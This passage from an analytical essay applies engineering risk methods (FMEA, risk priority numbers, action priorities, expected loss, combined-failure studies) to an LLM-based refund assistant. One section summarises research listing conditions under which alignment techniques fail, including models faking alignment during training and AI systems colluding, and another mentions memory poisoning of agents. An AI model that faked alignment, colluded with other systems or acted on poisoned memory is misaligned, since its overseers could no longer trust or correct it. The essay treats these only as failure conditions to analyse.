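*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for agents built on similar models that are vulnerable to the same inputs. It distinguishes this from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. In the refund assistant, conformity bias could arise if the second checking model saw the first one's approval. The shop could prevent that by hiding the first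 model's verdict from the second, but this wouldn't remove the weaknesses the two models already share.

### Shared failure modes among alignment techniques

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether AI alignment techniques, which are meant to keep AI systems from causing harm, would fail together. Developers increasingly plan to use several of these techniques at once, hoping that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

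The paper compares seven techniques:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another model gives the ratings according to written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, which trains a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor;
- debate, in which two models argue before a human judge;
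- representation engineering, which finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty;
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals;
- iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among AI helpers and the helpers learn from the combined result.

Dung and Mai then name seven general "failure modes". By this they mean conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, so these are closer to common causes than to failure modes as engineers list them. For each technique and each condition, they judge from the literature and from how the technique works whether it is vulnerable. Their table amounts to the following:

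| Condition | Vulnerable | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the extra cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
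| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven failure conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that it is very risky to rely only on these three techniques, which are also the cheapest to adopt. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but cost more, so Dung and Mai suggest public funding for such approaches. They also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because the last condition is the only one to which both are vulnerable. More generally, they argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different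 conditions, even if it is less reliable on its own.

The conclusion about the three feedback techniques has the best support because there is a mechanism behind it. All three add feedback to a model that has already gone through the usual training, so a problem that arises in that training can affect all of them. The case for combining debate with representation engineering is weaker because it depends on judgements about debate, and Dung and Mai themselves say that nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice.

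A table like this can't show how strongly failures are correlated. Suppose a condition has a 20% chance of arising. When it does, two techniques each fail half the time, independently of each other, and they never fail otherwise. Each technique then has a 10% chance of failing, and there is a 5% chance that both fail. That is five times the 1% expected if their failures were independent overall, but half the 10% expected if they were perfectly correlated. The table would look the same whether the chance of both failing was 5% or 10%. Two techniques that share no listed condition may also fail together because of an unlisted one.

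Some of Dung and Mai's individual judgements also differ between their table and their text. In the table, they list iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they write that its AI helpers may be prone to both. In the discussion, they describe representation engineering as vulnerable only to early deception, but in the table they add poor generalisation. They call the analysis exploratory and leave out monitoring and safety testing, which they consider promising additions because these methods work so differently from the others. The table is useful as a list of suspected common causes, but a developer can't use it to work out how much protection a second technique adds.

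### What a second, imperfect check is worth

Dependent checks can still be worth having. Two checking models with β = 0.3 let through 3.5% of wrong drafts, compared with 1% for two independent models and 10% for one model alone. Knight and Leveson's counts for the students' programs also imply a large improvement. An average pair failed together on about 13 tests in a million, which is more than the fewer than one expected from independent pairs but far less than the 702 or so that a single program failed on average.

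The second check's largest cost may be false alarms. Suppose it rejects 2% of the month's 9,900 correct drafts, and an employee needs $3 worth of time to review each rejection. That costs $594 a month, or less if the first model would have rejected some of them anyway. The check prevents 6.5 wrong payments of $80 each, which saves $520. With independent models, it would prevent nine and save $720.

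The shop gets more from the second check if it can lower β. Reducing β from 0.3 to 0.1 would cut double misses from 3.5% to 1.8%, about as much as halving the miss rate of both models would. The most direct way to lower β is to give the second model its own source for the policy, such as the file that the policy's owner edits. Someone then has to maintain the second connection and decide which source is right when they differ.

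Choosing a model from another family should also help, but probably not enormously. In the Hugging Face data, with other traits held equal, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, and sharing an architecture added about 8 points. Models that shared neither still agreed far more often than the 13% expected by chance. The shop would also have to pay a second provider, maintain a second set of prompts and perhaps accept a weaker model.

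A weaker model can be the better second checker. Suppose the shop's existing checker misses 10% of wrong drafts. Candidate A misses 10% of all wrong drafts but 35% of those the existing checker misses. Candidate B misses 15% of all wrong drafts but only 20% of those the existing checker misses. Adding A would leave 3.5% of wrong drafts undetected, while adding B would leave 2%. Dung and Mai's argument for preferring different techniques applies here to the choice of a second checker. The shop has to compare the candidates on wrong drafts that its existing checker has missed, because their overall miss rates would favor A.

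Specialised checkers can together catch more mistakes than checkers that fail independently. If one checker misses only wrong dates and the other misses only wrong amounts, no draft with a single mistake gets past both. Their failures are negatively dependent, which the beta-factor model can't represent. The team would have to test both checkers on both kinds of mistake to confirm that each catches what the other misses.

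Ordinary code is the check that differs most from a language model. A short program could take the purchase date from the order database, count the days and block any refund after day 30. It would have stopped both the jacket refund and the euro customer's refund, whatever the models had read. It costs little to run, but it covers only rules that someone can write down exactly, and it can't judge whether a photo shows a defective zip. It can also fail for the same reason as the models. If the manager who wrote the policy page also told the programmer that the limit was 60 days, the code and both models would approve the jacket refund.

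## How single failures are scored and ranked

The refund team has 40 failure modes on its list and time for about five repairs, so it needs a ranking. Engineers usually rank failures with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which scores each way a system can fail separately. The US military introduced the method in 1949. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and it has since spread to medical products and hospitals, as Barsalou recounts in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (2022).

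### The risk priority number

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out the usual procedure in seven steps. For the old policy page, the refund team might fill them in like this:

1. List what each component has to do. The search has to return the current policy.
2. List how each function can go wrong. The search returns an outdated policy.
3. Work out the effect and score its severity from 1 to 10. The shop pays $80 that it doesn't owe, which the team scores as 4.
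4. Find the cause and score how often it occurs, from 1 to 10. Nobody removed the old page from the index, and the team scores this as 5.
5. List the existing checks and score how hard the failure is to detect, from 1 to 10. The checking model stops about half of the wrong drafts, so the team chooses 5.
6. Multiply the three scores. The result, 4 × 5 × 5 = 100, is the risk priority number (RPN).
7. Decide on repairs, starting with the highest RPN.

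(Rismani and colleagues word the detection scale the other way round, but the product makes sense only if 10 means hardest to detect.)

After a repair, the team scores the failure again. Most repairs lower the occurrence or detection score. Severity describes how bad the failure is once it happens, so lowering it usually requires changing the design, such as by limiting refunds to $20 unless an employee has seen them.

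Another of the 40 failure modes is far more serious. The payment program can write to the customer database, and a bug could make it delete all the records. The team guesses that this would happen once in 50 months, and gives the failure a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detection score of 5. The product is again 100, so this failure ranks the same as the series of $80 mistakes.

Multiplying the scores treats them as quantities, but they are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Bowles's *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005) raises this objection among others, and calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

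Ranks can greatly understate differences in frequency. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) uses a scale on which an occurrence score of 1 means a frequency below 0.01% and a score of 10 means a frequency above 5%. A failure scored 10 is therefore at least 500 times as frequent as one scored 1, but it counts only ten times as much in the product. If every step on all three scales multiplied the real quantity by the same factor, the scores would behave like logarithms, and it would be right to add them. The database would then get 17 points and the old page 14. But nobody has shown that the steps are equal, so adding the scores isn't reliable either.

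Bowles also objects to gaps in the scale and to its uneven sensitivity. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are products of three scores, and none lies between 900 and 1,000. Raising the occurrence score by one point adds 1 to the RPN if the other two scores are both 1, and 100 if they are both 10.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) describes problems with risk matrices, which are grids that turn a frequency category and a severity category into a priority. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can even do worse than chance if frequent failures tend to be mild and severe ones rare, as we would expect in a product that people have been repairing for a while. Suppose a shop rates a failure as frequent if it has at least 50 cases a month and as costly if each case costs at least $50. A failure with 45 cases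 at $45 each costs $2,025 a month but gets the lowest rating, because it is neither frequent nor costly. One with 60 cases at $10 each costs only $600 a month but gets a medium rating, because it is frequent.

### The car industry's action priorities

Car companies knew about the problem with severity for years. Their earlier approach already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number (RPN), according to Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Major Advance* (2020). The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American industry body, also advised against using the RPN as the main measure of risk in its machinery manual, whose second edition is AIAG (2012). In June 2019, the AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaces the RPN with tables of "action priority" (AIAG, 2019).

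The tables assign high, medium or low priority to every combination of the three scores. They give most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection. For detection scores of 5 and 6, the priorities are as follows, according to Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a help page from a company that sells FMEA software:

| Severity | Occurrence 1 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
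| 9–10 | Low | Medium | High | High | High |
| 7–8 | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| 4–6 | Low | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

If a failure is high priority, the team must either improve its prevention or detection, or document why the existing measures are enough. If it is medium priority, the team should do one of these, and if it is low priority, the team may do nothing. The database is now rated medium and the old page low, which is the order most people would want.

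Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of scores to compare the two methods. Of the 3,199 combinations with high priority, 249 had an RPN below 100, so a company that acted only on RPNs of 100 or more would have missed them. Another 625 of the 10,000 had low priority but an RPN of at least 100. Some combinations are more common than others in real lists of failures, so the proportions will differ from company to company.

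The tables still depend on someone choosing the right occurrence score, so the team has to decide what it is counting before it scores anything. The database has a severity of 10 and a detection score of 5, which makes its priority low at an occurrence of 1, medium at 2 and high at 4. A failure once in 50 months is also one failure in 500,000 requests, or 0.0002%. On the scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, that is an occurrence of 1, so the priority is low. If the team counts months instead, the frequency is 2%, which is much higher on the same scale, and the priority is high.

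Cox's criticism of coarse categories applies here too. Suppose the team scores the payment program's ten double payments a month as 4 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 3 for detection. This failure then gets the same low priority as the old page, so the tables give no reason to repair either one first, although the old page costs four times as much.

### Expected loss, and how sure the team is of it

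The refund team can avoid scores altogether where it knows frequencies and costs. The expected loss from a failure is the average number of times it happens in a month multiplied by what it costs each time. Leaving the shared memory aside for now:

| Failure | Times a month | Cost each time | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database deleted | 0.02 | $200,000 | $4,000 |
| Wrong payments from the old policy page | 40 | $80 | $3,200 |
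| Double payments | 10 | $80 | $800 |

These numbers have a common unit, so the team can add them and compare them with each other and with the cost of a repair. The database ranks first, but this depends on a guess about how often it will be deleted. The team can count wrong payments, but it has never seen the database deleted. If the guess could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true frequency is between once in 500 months and once in five, and the expected loss is between $400 and $40,000 a month. The database would be the smallest of the three problems at the lower end of that range, and would cost more than 12 times as much as the old page at the upper end.

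Waiting for data won't settle this quickly. By the rule of three, a year without a deletion only rules out deletions happening more than once every four months on average.

The team can more usefully calculate how often the deletion would have to happen to change the ranking. The deletion would cost as much as the old page if it happened 3,200/200,000 = 0.016 times a month, or about once every five years, and as much as the double payments if it happened about once every 21 years. So the team only needs to judge whether a deletion every five years is plausible, without estimating an exact frequency. An engineer may be able to judge this from the payment program's permissions and how often similar programs have deleted data elsewhere.

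The team should also show the ranges with the ranking. For example, if the counts of 40 and 10 come from a single month, chance alone gives them 95% ranges of about 29 to 54 and 5 to 18.

| Failure | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database deleted | $4,000 | $400–$40,000 |
| Wrong payments from the old policy page | $3,200 | $2,300–$4,400 |
| Double payments | $800 | $400–$1,500 |

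The last two ranges don't overlap, so the old page almost certainly costs more than the double payments. The database's range covers both of the others, so nobody knows where it ranks. If the team spreads its belief about the true frequency evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the lower tenfold range is as likely as the upper one, there is a 55% chance that the database costs more than the old page and a 15% chance that it costs less than the double payments.

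The same assumption gives an average loss of about $8,600 a month, more than twice the best estimate, because the high frequencies raise the average much more than the low ones reduce it. A team that uses only its middle guess will therefore tend to rank rare disasters too low, at least if its guesses are wrong by similar factors in both directions.

A one-in-50 chance of losing $200,000 has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $4,000, but a shop that would go bankrupt if it lost $200,000 should rank the database higher than expected loss alone suggests. Some harms, such as injuries, are also hard to price. Giving severity the most weight, as the car industry's tables do, is a crude way to account for both problems.

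### FMEA on machine-learning systems

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who managed the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems at six companies. The researchers showed them FMEA and a hazard analysis method that starts from the losses to avoid. They concluded that such methods could give the work a suitable structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. The interviews recorded first impressions, so they don't show how many failures FMEA would find.

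Mercolli and colleagues scored failures in a hospital example where a model marks suspected tumours on a scan and physicians then decide on the treatment. They gave a hardware failure an RPN of 5, an unsuitable input 30, and a non-robust model 240 (occurrence 3, severity 8, detection 10). They warn that their numbers are illustrative, that such scores are subjective, and that multiplying them may not reflect the true risk. One advantage of the method is that the hospital can include the model without understanding it, by assuming the worst about its robustness and protecting the patient elsewhere in the process.

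Mercolli and colleagues added a fault tree to their FMEA. In the tree, a wrong output harms the patient only if the physicians also fail to notice it, so better review by physicians can make up for a weak model. The FMEA table cannot represent this AND gate, so the analyst has to account for it by lowering the model's detection score in a second round.

In *Analysis of Systemic Failures in Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, Perreault and Gallegos (2026) looked at real entries from a large medical device maker and discuss four, one of which concerns an algorithm with AI elements. The action priorities in this table come from applying the car industry's tables to the company's scores.

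| Failure mode | Severity × occurrence × detection | Action priority | What Perreault and Gallegos report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor too slow for image stabilisation | 8 × 5 × 1 = 40 | Medium | The company accepted the risk and later had to correct the product |
| System shuts down when it overheats | 8 × 5 × 5 = 200 | Medium | The entry describes what the system is meant to do |
| Display controls crash the system | 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 | Low | The team knew in advance that it would take no action |
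| AI-based algorithm draws borders in the wrong place | 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 | Low | The project fell behind because nobody could predict when training would be good enough |

The highest-scoring entry isn't a failure, and the lowest-scoring one later needed a correction. Perreault and Gallegos picked these entries to illustrate known problems, so we can't infer how common such mistakes are. But in both the first and last entries, the team took credit for detecting the failure with tests that turned out to be ineffective or could not work until the model was trained. With a detection score of 7, the slow processor would have had an RPN of 280 and the AI algorithm 210, making both high priority.

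Perreault and Gallegos suggest focusing on parts that are new, unique or reused under changed conditions, and counting something as a failure mode only if it violates a stated requirement. The second rule would have removed the overheating entry. That rule is harder to apply to a language model because, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out, precise requirements are harder to write for systems with machine-learning components. The refund team can require that the search return the current policy, but "the drafting model reads the customer's email correctly" doesn't define what counts as correct. Occurrence scores are also less stable for a model than for a mechanical part, because the model's error rate rises when cases that were rare in its training data become common.

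Reviewers of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) agree most about what it leaves out. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reports that FMEA often misses unexpected interactions between components and risks at the interfaces between them, and that it becomes speculative for new technology with no failure history. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommends FMEA for AI projects in its guide *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, but warns that it can't detect complex ethical failures at the level of the whole system. Barsalou notes that FMEA doesn't consider failures caused by several events occurring together.

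The euro customer's refund is a combined failure. If the team scores the misread date and the skipped check separately, each gets a severity of 1 and ends up at the bottom of the list, although together they cost the shop $4,000 a month.

Ignoring existing safeguards in the first round of scoring, as Mercolli and colleagues do, is a partial remedy within the method. The misread date then gets the severity of a wrong payment, and the team has to ask which check prevents that payment and whether anyone has tested it. This works for a fault combined with a failed safeguard, because the detection score can account for the safeguard. It doesn't help with two faults that are each harmless for some other reason, such as two prompt instructions that cause trouble only together.

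### Cascades on a list of risks

Security organisations have begun to publish lists of risks for AI agents, which a team might use to fill in its FMEA. The best known is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit. According to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025), the list has separate entries for cascading failures, memory poisoning (in which an attacker corrupts what an agent remembers) and insecure communication between agents.

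These entries overlap. *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, Henderson and Nagpal's early public draft of the OWASP entry, lists hallucinations, malicious inputs, corrupted tools and compromised memory as errors that can start a cascade. So an attack that corrupts one agent's memory and spreads to others belongs under two headings. A ranking would then count the same loss twice, though in a checklist the overlap does no harm and may even help, since it gives the team two chances to think of the problem.

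The hospital example has the same overlap. Mercolli and colleagues score the model's wrong output once as a failure of the model (RPN up to 240) and again as a cause of a wrong reading by the physicians (RPN 120). Each entry is reasonable by itself, but neither number measures the risk from wrong outputs, and adding them would be meaningless.

For the refund assistant, the simplest solution is to count the whole cascade's losses in the entry for the fault that starts it, so the cascade needs no entry of its own. The old page causes 40 wrong payments directly. At r = 0.5, the precedents in the shared memory double that number, which raises the page's expected loss from $3,200 to $6,400 a month. At r = 0.9, the expected loss is $32,000 a month. Leaving the cascade out of the page's entry could therefore rank the page far too low.

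Attributing every loss to the fault that started it works poorly when many faults spread by the same route. Suppose three faults each cause 40 wrong payments a month, and the system's memory doubles the total from 120 to 240. Removing any one fault would prevent 80 wrong payments, while stopping the memory from storing unchecked decisions would prevent 120. But this method would attribute no losses to the memory, because the memory never starts an error.

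A path can therefore go on the same list as the faults if the team ranks repairs by what each would save. But the savings can overlap. Removing one fault and repairing the memory saves 160 payments, not the 200 you get by adding their separate savings, because the memory can't double payments that the fault no longer causes. After each repair, the team has to recalculate the remaining savings before choosing the next one.

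## The case for fixing likely, serious single failures first

The refund team's ranking covers the failures it knows about, but nobody has examined most of the 780 pairs. If the team starts at the top of its list anyway, it relies on an argument like this one:

1. Effort is limited, so the team can't examine and repair everything.
2. The team can estimate single failures better than combinations.
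3. Single failures carry most of the loss that the team can reduce now.
4. Repairing a single failure also removes every combination that needs it.
5. Repairs seldom create failures worse than the ones they remove.

Therefore, as long as the team understands interactions poorly, it should first repair the single failures that are likely and serious.

This argument applies only to poorly understood combinations, meaning those whose losses nobody knows. Together, the misread date and the skipped check cost the shop $4,000 a month, which is as much as the best estimate for the deleted database and more than the old policy page costs. Once the team knows this, the pair belongs near the top of the list.

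### Limited effort

Few people would dispute the first premise. Even NASA flew the Space Shuttle with thousands of open problems. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, report that the Shuttle had over 4,000 components in the two most critical categories, where a failure could mean the loss of the vehicle. At any time, it also had over 3,000 waivers to fly with problems that engineers had not completely resolved.

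One can still object that the premise takes the system as given. The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* that some systems could kill so many people at once that we should abandon them, scale them back sharply or redesign them completely. On this view, even the best five repairs would not make such a system acceptable.

The objection also applies, on a smaller scale, to the refund assistant, which can't kill anyone. The payment program can delete the customer database only because somebody gave it write access. The team could remove that access instead of estimating how often a bug will damage the database. The list of possible repairs should therefore include removing parts and permissions, which a team checking its components for bugs may overlook.

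### Estimates of single failures and of pairs

Pairs of failures are rarer than single failures, and measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring a single effect. Errors in the estimates also multiply. If the team's estimate of each failure's probability could be wrong by a factor of 3, its estimate for the pair could be wrong by a factor of 9 even if the two failures are independent, and by more if they aren't.

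But the estimates for single failures may be inaccurate too. Reid and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on multi-agent systems, point out that interactions between agents can make existing failure modes more or less likely. Suppose the drafting model misreads 1% of dates when tested on its own, but 3% in the live assistant, where it also sees precedents from the shared memory, some of which write the month first. A team using the 1% figure would rank this failure far too low. If the team instead measures the rate in the running assistant, the figure will include the effects of the memory, and the team can rank the failure correctly without knowing why the rate is 3%.

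The harm from a failure mode can be harder to measure than its frequency. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST taxonomy, a list of ways multi-agent systems fail, to agents that investigate problems in computer systems. It found that agents running on Gemini 3 Flash repeated a step, which MAST counts as a failure, in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. A team that looked only at failed runs might put step repetition near the top of its list of failures to fix, although it may do no harm.

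The second premise is therefore best read as a comparison between typical cases, with exceptions in both directions. The team can only guess how often the database will be deleted, because it has never seen that happen, but it can count the 50 wrong payments a month that the misread date and the skipped check cause together.

Even where the premise is true, it doesn't show that single failures do more harm. A team that ignored combinations just because it couldn't measure them could overlook the more serious failures. The argument needs the third premise to rule this out.

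### Forty failures against 780 pairs

Suppose each of the 40 failure modes has a 1% chance of occurring in a given week, independently of the others, and each causes the same loss. The team should then expect 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 single failures a week. Each of the 780 possible pairs has a 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 chance of occurring, so the team should expect 780 × 0.0001 = 0.078 pairs a week. For pairs to matter as much as single failures, the interaction between two failures would have to cause about five times the harm of a single failure (0.4/0.078 ≈ 5.1), in addition to the harm the two cause separately.

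The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Single losses a week | Pairs a week | Extra harm per pair needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 modes at 1%, independent | 0.4 | 0.078 | 5.1 times |
| The same, but only 8 of the pairs interact | 0.4 | 0.0008 | 500 times |
| The same, but all pairs are ten times likelier | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.5 times |
| 40 modes at 5%, independent | 2.0 | 1.95 | about equal |
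| 200 modes at 1%, independent | 2.0 | 1.99 | about equal |
| 40 modes at 1%, but checks stop 99% of single losses and no pairs | 0.004 | 0.078 | 0.05 times |

If dependence makes every pair ten times likelier, pairs already lead at equal harm. The same happens without any dependence if the system has enough failure modes, or if they are common enough. For n independent modes with probability p, the ratio of pairs to single failures is

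[n(n − 1)/2 × p²] / (np) = (n − 1)p/2

Here (n − 1)p is the average number of other failures present when one occurs. When that number is 2, there are as many pairs as single failures. This also holds for dependent failures if the actual average is used in place of (n − 1)p. A team can therefore roughly check the third premise by counting how many other failures were present in each of its recent incidents. The average would be about 0.4 in the first row of the table and 3.9 in the third.

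An average of 3.9 seems implausible for 40 failure modes in five components, because dependence is more likely among failures that share a cause. If only the 140 pairs within a single component are ten times as likely, the team should expect 0.14 + 0.064 = 0.204 pairs a week, and a pair would have to do about twice the harm of a single failure for the total harm from pairs to match that from single failures. Where the beta-factor model applies, the shared cause is itself a single event, such as a bad model update. If the team can name that cause, it can add it to the list and assign it the whole loss, including that from all the pairs it produces. Dependence therefore weakens the third premise mainly when nobody has recognised the cause.

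The second row shows how much it matters whether most pairs interact at all. If only eight pairs do, each has to cause 500 times the loss of a single failure, or $40,000 if a single failure causes a loss of $80. The shop's customer database is worth $200,000, so a few pairs that could destroy it would be enough.

### How many conditions a software failure needs

Starting in 1999, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counted how many conditions it took to trigger failures in real software. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compares the results.

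The earliest of these counts used 15 years of medical device recalls. Of the 342 that involved software, 109 had descriptions detailed enough to count the conditions. Testing every pair of settings could have revealed 97% of the flaws in those 109. Only three flaws needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and his co-authors added 329 error reports from a large NASA data system still in development. They conclude that most of the failures in these collections needed only one wrong value and none needed more than six.

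Under what NIST calls the interaction rule, one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. NIST's *Our Research Program* says that a limit of six factors has held in "thousands of failure reports".

But the proportions vary a lot between programs. In LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing*, the share of faults that tests of all pairs of input values would find ranges from 50 to 97%. One of the less favourable results comes from an early AI system, the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. According to Kuhn and colleagues, these tests found over 80% of the bugs that affected whether the planner found a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

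The limit of six conditions comes from failures that people have reported and understood, and more complex faults are possible. *Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2014) describes a test program whose planted faults needed up to nine. A failure in the field that needed nine might occur so rarely that nobody worked out its cause.

The larger difficulty for the third premise is that a condition isn't a fault. Consider a device that fails when its altitude setting is 0 metres and its flow is below 2.2 litres a minute. Both are normal settings. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* shows how such a failure can arise in the code. The program checks whether the altitude is 0, then whether the flow is below 2.2, and runs the faulty line only if both are true. One repair removes the fault. This is a single fault that needs two conditions to become active, like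 the refund assistant's old policy page, which needed a late return and a search that ranked it first.

The interaction rule suggests that teams can find most software failures without testing large combinations. It doesn't measure how many failures needed two faults. It also counts every failure equally, whether it misplaced a button or stopped an infusion pump, so it can't be used to identify which failures cause most of the loss.

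### Interactions in planned experiments

Li, Sudarsanam and Frey's *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments* (2006) is about a different kind of interaction. In a factorial experiment, researchers change several factors, such as temperature and machine speed, and measure the result for different combinations. The three researchers reanalysed 113 data sets from published experiments and counted how many effects stood out from the noise.

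About 41% of the factors had a clear effect of their own, compared with about 11% of the possible two-factor interactions. Factors were also more likely to interact if they had clear effects of their own. Pairs interacted in about 33% of cases when both factors had a clear effect, about 4.5% when only one did, and about 0.5% when neither did.

These results support fixing single failures first more directly than NIST's do, because they measure the size of effects. If failures behaved the same way, a team that fixed every failure that is harmful on its own would also remove most of the harmful interactions.

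But experimenters choose factors they can vary within a normal range, and they seldom study systems designed so that no single change can harm them. Safety checks serve exactly that purpose, so a designer who adds them is deliberately creating pairs of faults in which neither fault matters alone, such as the misread date and the skipped check. In a system with many checks, such pairs are probably much more common than 0.5%.

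### Failures of distributed systems

The third study seems to give less support for fixing single failures first. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop file system, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They sampled randomly from reports that developers had marked as severe, and reproduced 73 of the failures.

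Of the failures, 23% needed only one input event to trigger them, 50% needed two, 17% needed three, and the rest needed four or more. The order of events mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one.

Many of these events are normal operations. In one failure of the Hadoop file system, a user uploads a file and adds more data to it, and then an administrator starts another machine. The system should copy the file to the new machine, but the copying never succeeds because the system updated the file's version number in one place and not in another when the user added data. The file may then be lost if the first machine breaks. This failure requires all three events in that order, but the only fault is the missing update.

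The finding that 77% of failures need several events therefore doesn't contradict the third premise. But Yuan and colleagues also looked at the 48 catastrophic failures, which cut off all or most users or lost their data. In 92% of these, a first fault produced an error that need not have been serious, and then the system handled the error incorrectly. These are combined failures in the strict sense, because the code that failed second was meant to handle the error. Incorrect error handling played a part in only 25% of the other failures.

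For example, a MapReduce developer had left only a "TODO" comment and a log message where the code to handle one error should have been. When a central program restarted at a rare moment, jobs hung across a cluster of 4,000 machines. Neither the restart nor the unfinished handler would have caused the hang alone.

Single faults may well cause the most failures in these systems, but pairs of faults cause by far the most disasters. Since a disaster does much more harm than an ordinary failure, this is strong evidence against the third premise for systems like these.

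The second fault was often easy to find. Yuan and colleagues estimate that simple tests of the error-handling code could have revealed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error handler was empty or only wrote to the log, shut everything down in response to far too many kinds of error, or contained a note that it was unfinished. A developer could find these mistakes without knowing which first fault would trigger the handler. A team could therefore have removed many of these hard-to-predict pairs of faults by treating a broken handler as a serious single failure.

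The refund team can do the same with its checks. If it scores every broken safeguard by the harm the safeguard is supposed to prevent, the skipped date check moves up from the bottom of the FMEA, and the team doesn't have to list the faults that the skipped check might combine with.

### Counts for AI systems

No comparable count seems to exist for AI systems. Researchers have labelled thousands of failed runs, but they have mostly recorded what went wrong rather than how many faults it took to cause the failure. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes the best-known collection, MAST-Data, as more than 1,600 annotated runs with 14 failure modes.

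Some labelling schemes cannot record combined failures. *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in several languages, assigns each failed run exactly one of five failure modes. Other schemes allow several labels per run. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers 3,211 failed runs, and in 78.6% of them the agents both failed to recover from a problem and failed to reach a sound joint decision. The paper concludes that these failures come less from isolated first mistakes than from failures of repair, verification and agreement. But two labels on the same run may describe the same event, since agents that ignore a correction will usually also agree on a wrong answer.

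The closest parallel to Yuan and colleagues' result comes from the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, or roughly 60 runs, no agent acted on that evidence. This resembles a fault followed by bad error handling, but an agent that overlooks a warning is at fault only if looking for such warnings was part of its job. To count combined failures, researchers would have to correct one suspected fault at a time in each run and see whether the failure disappears.

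### Perrow and Cook on accidents in complex systems

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it as *Normal Accidents* in 1984. In his terms, a system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. It is tightly coupled if processes run fast, in a fixed order and with little slack, so that operators can't isolate a failed part or wait until they understand it. Perrow holds that in systems with both properties, unforeseen interactions between failures will sooner or later cause accidents, however hard people try to prevent them.

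Perrow's main example is the Three Mile Island accident, which he traces to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators would have easily handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted.

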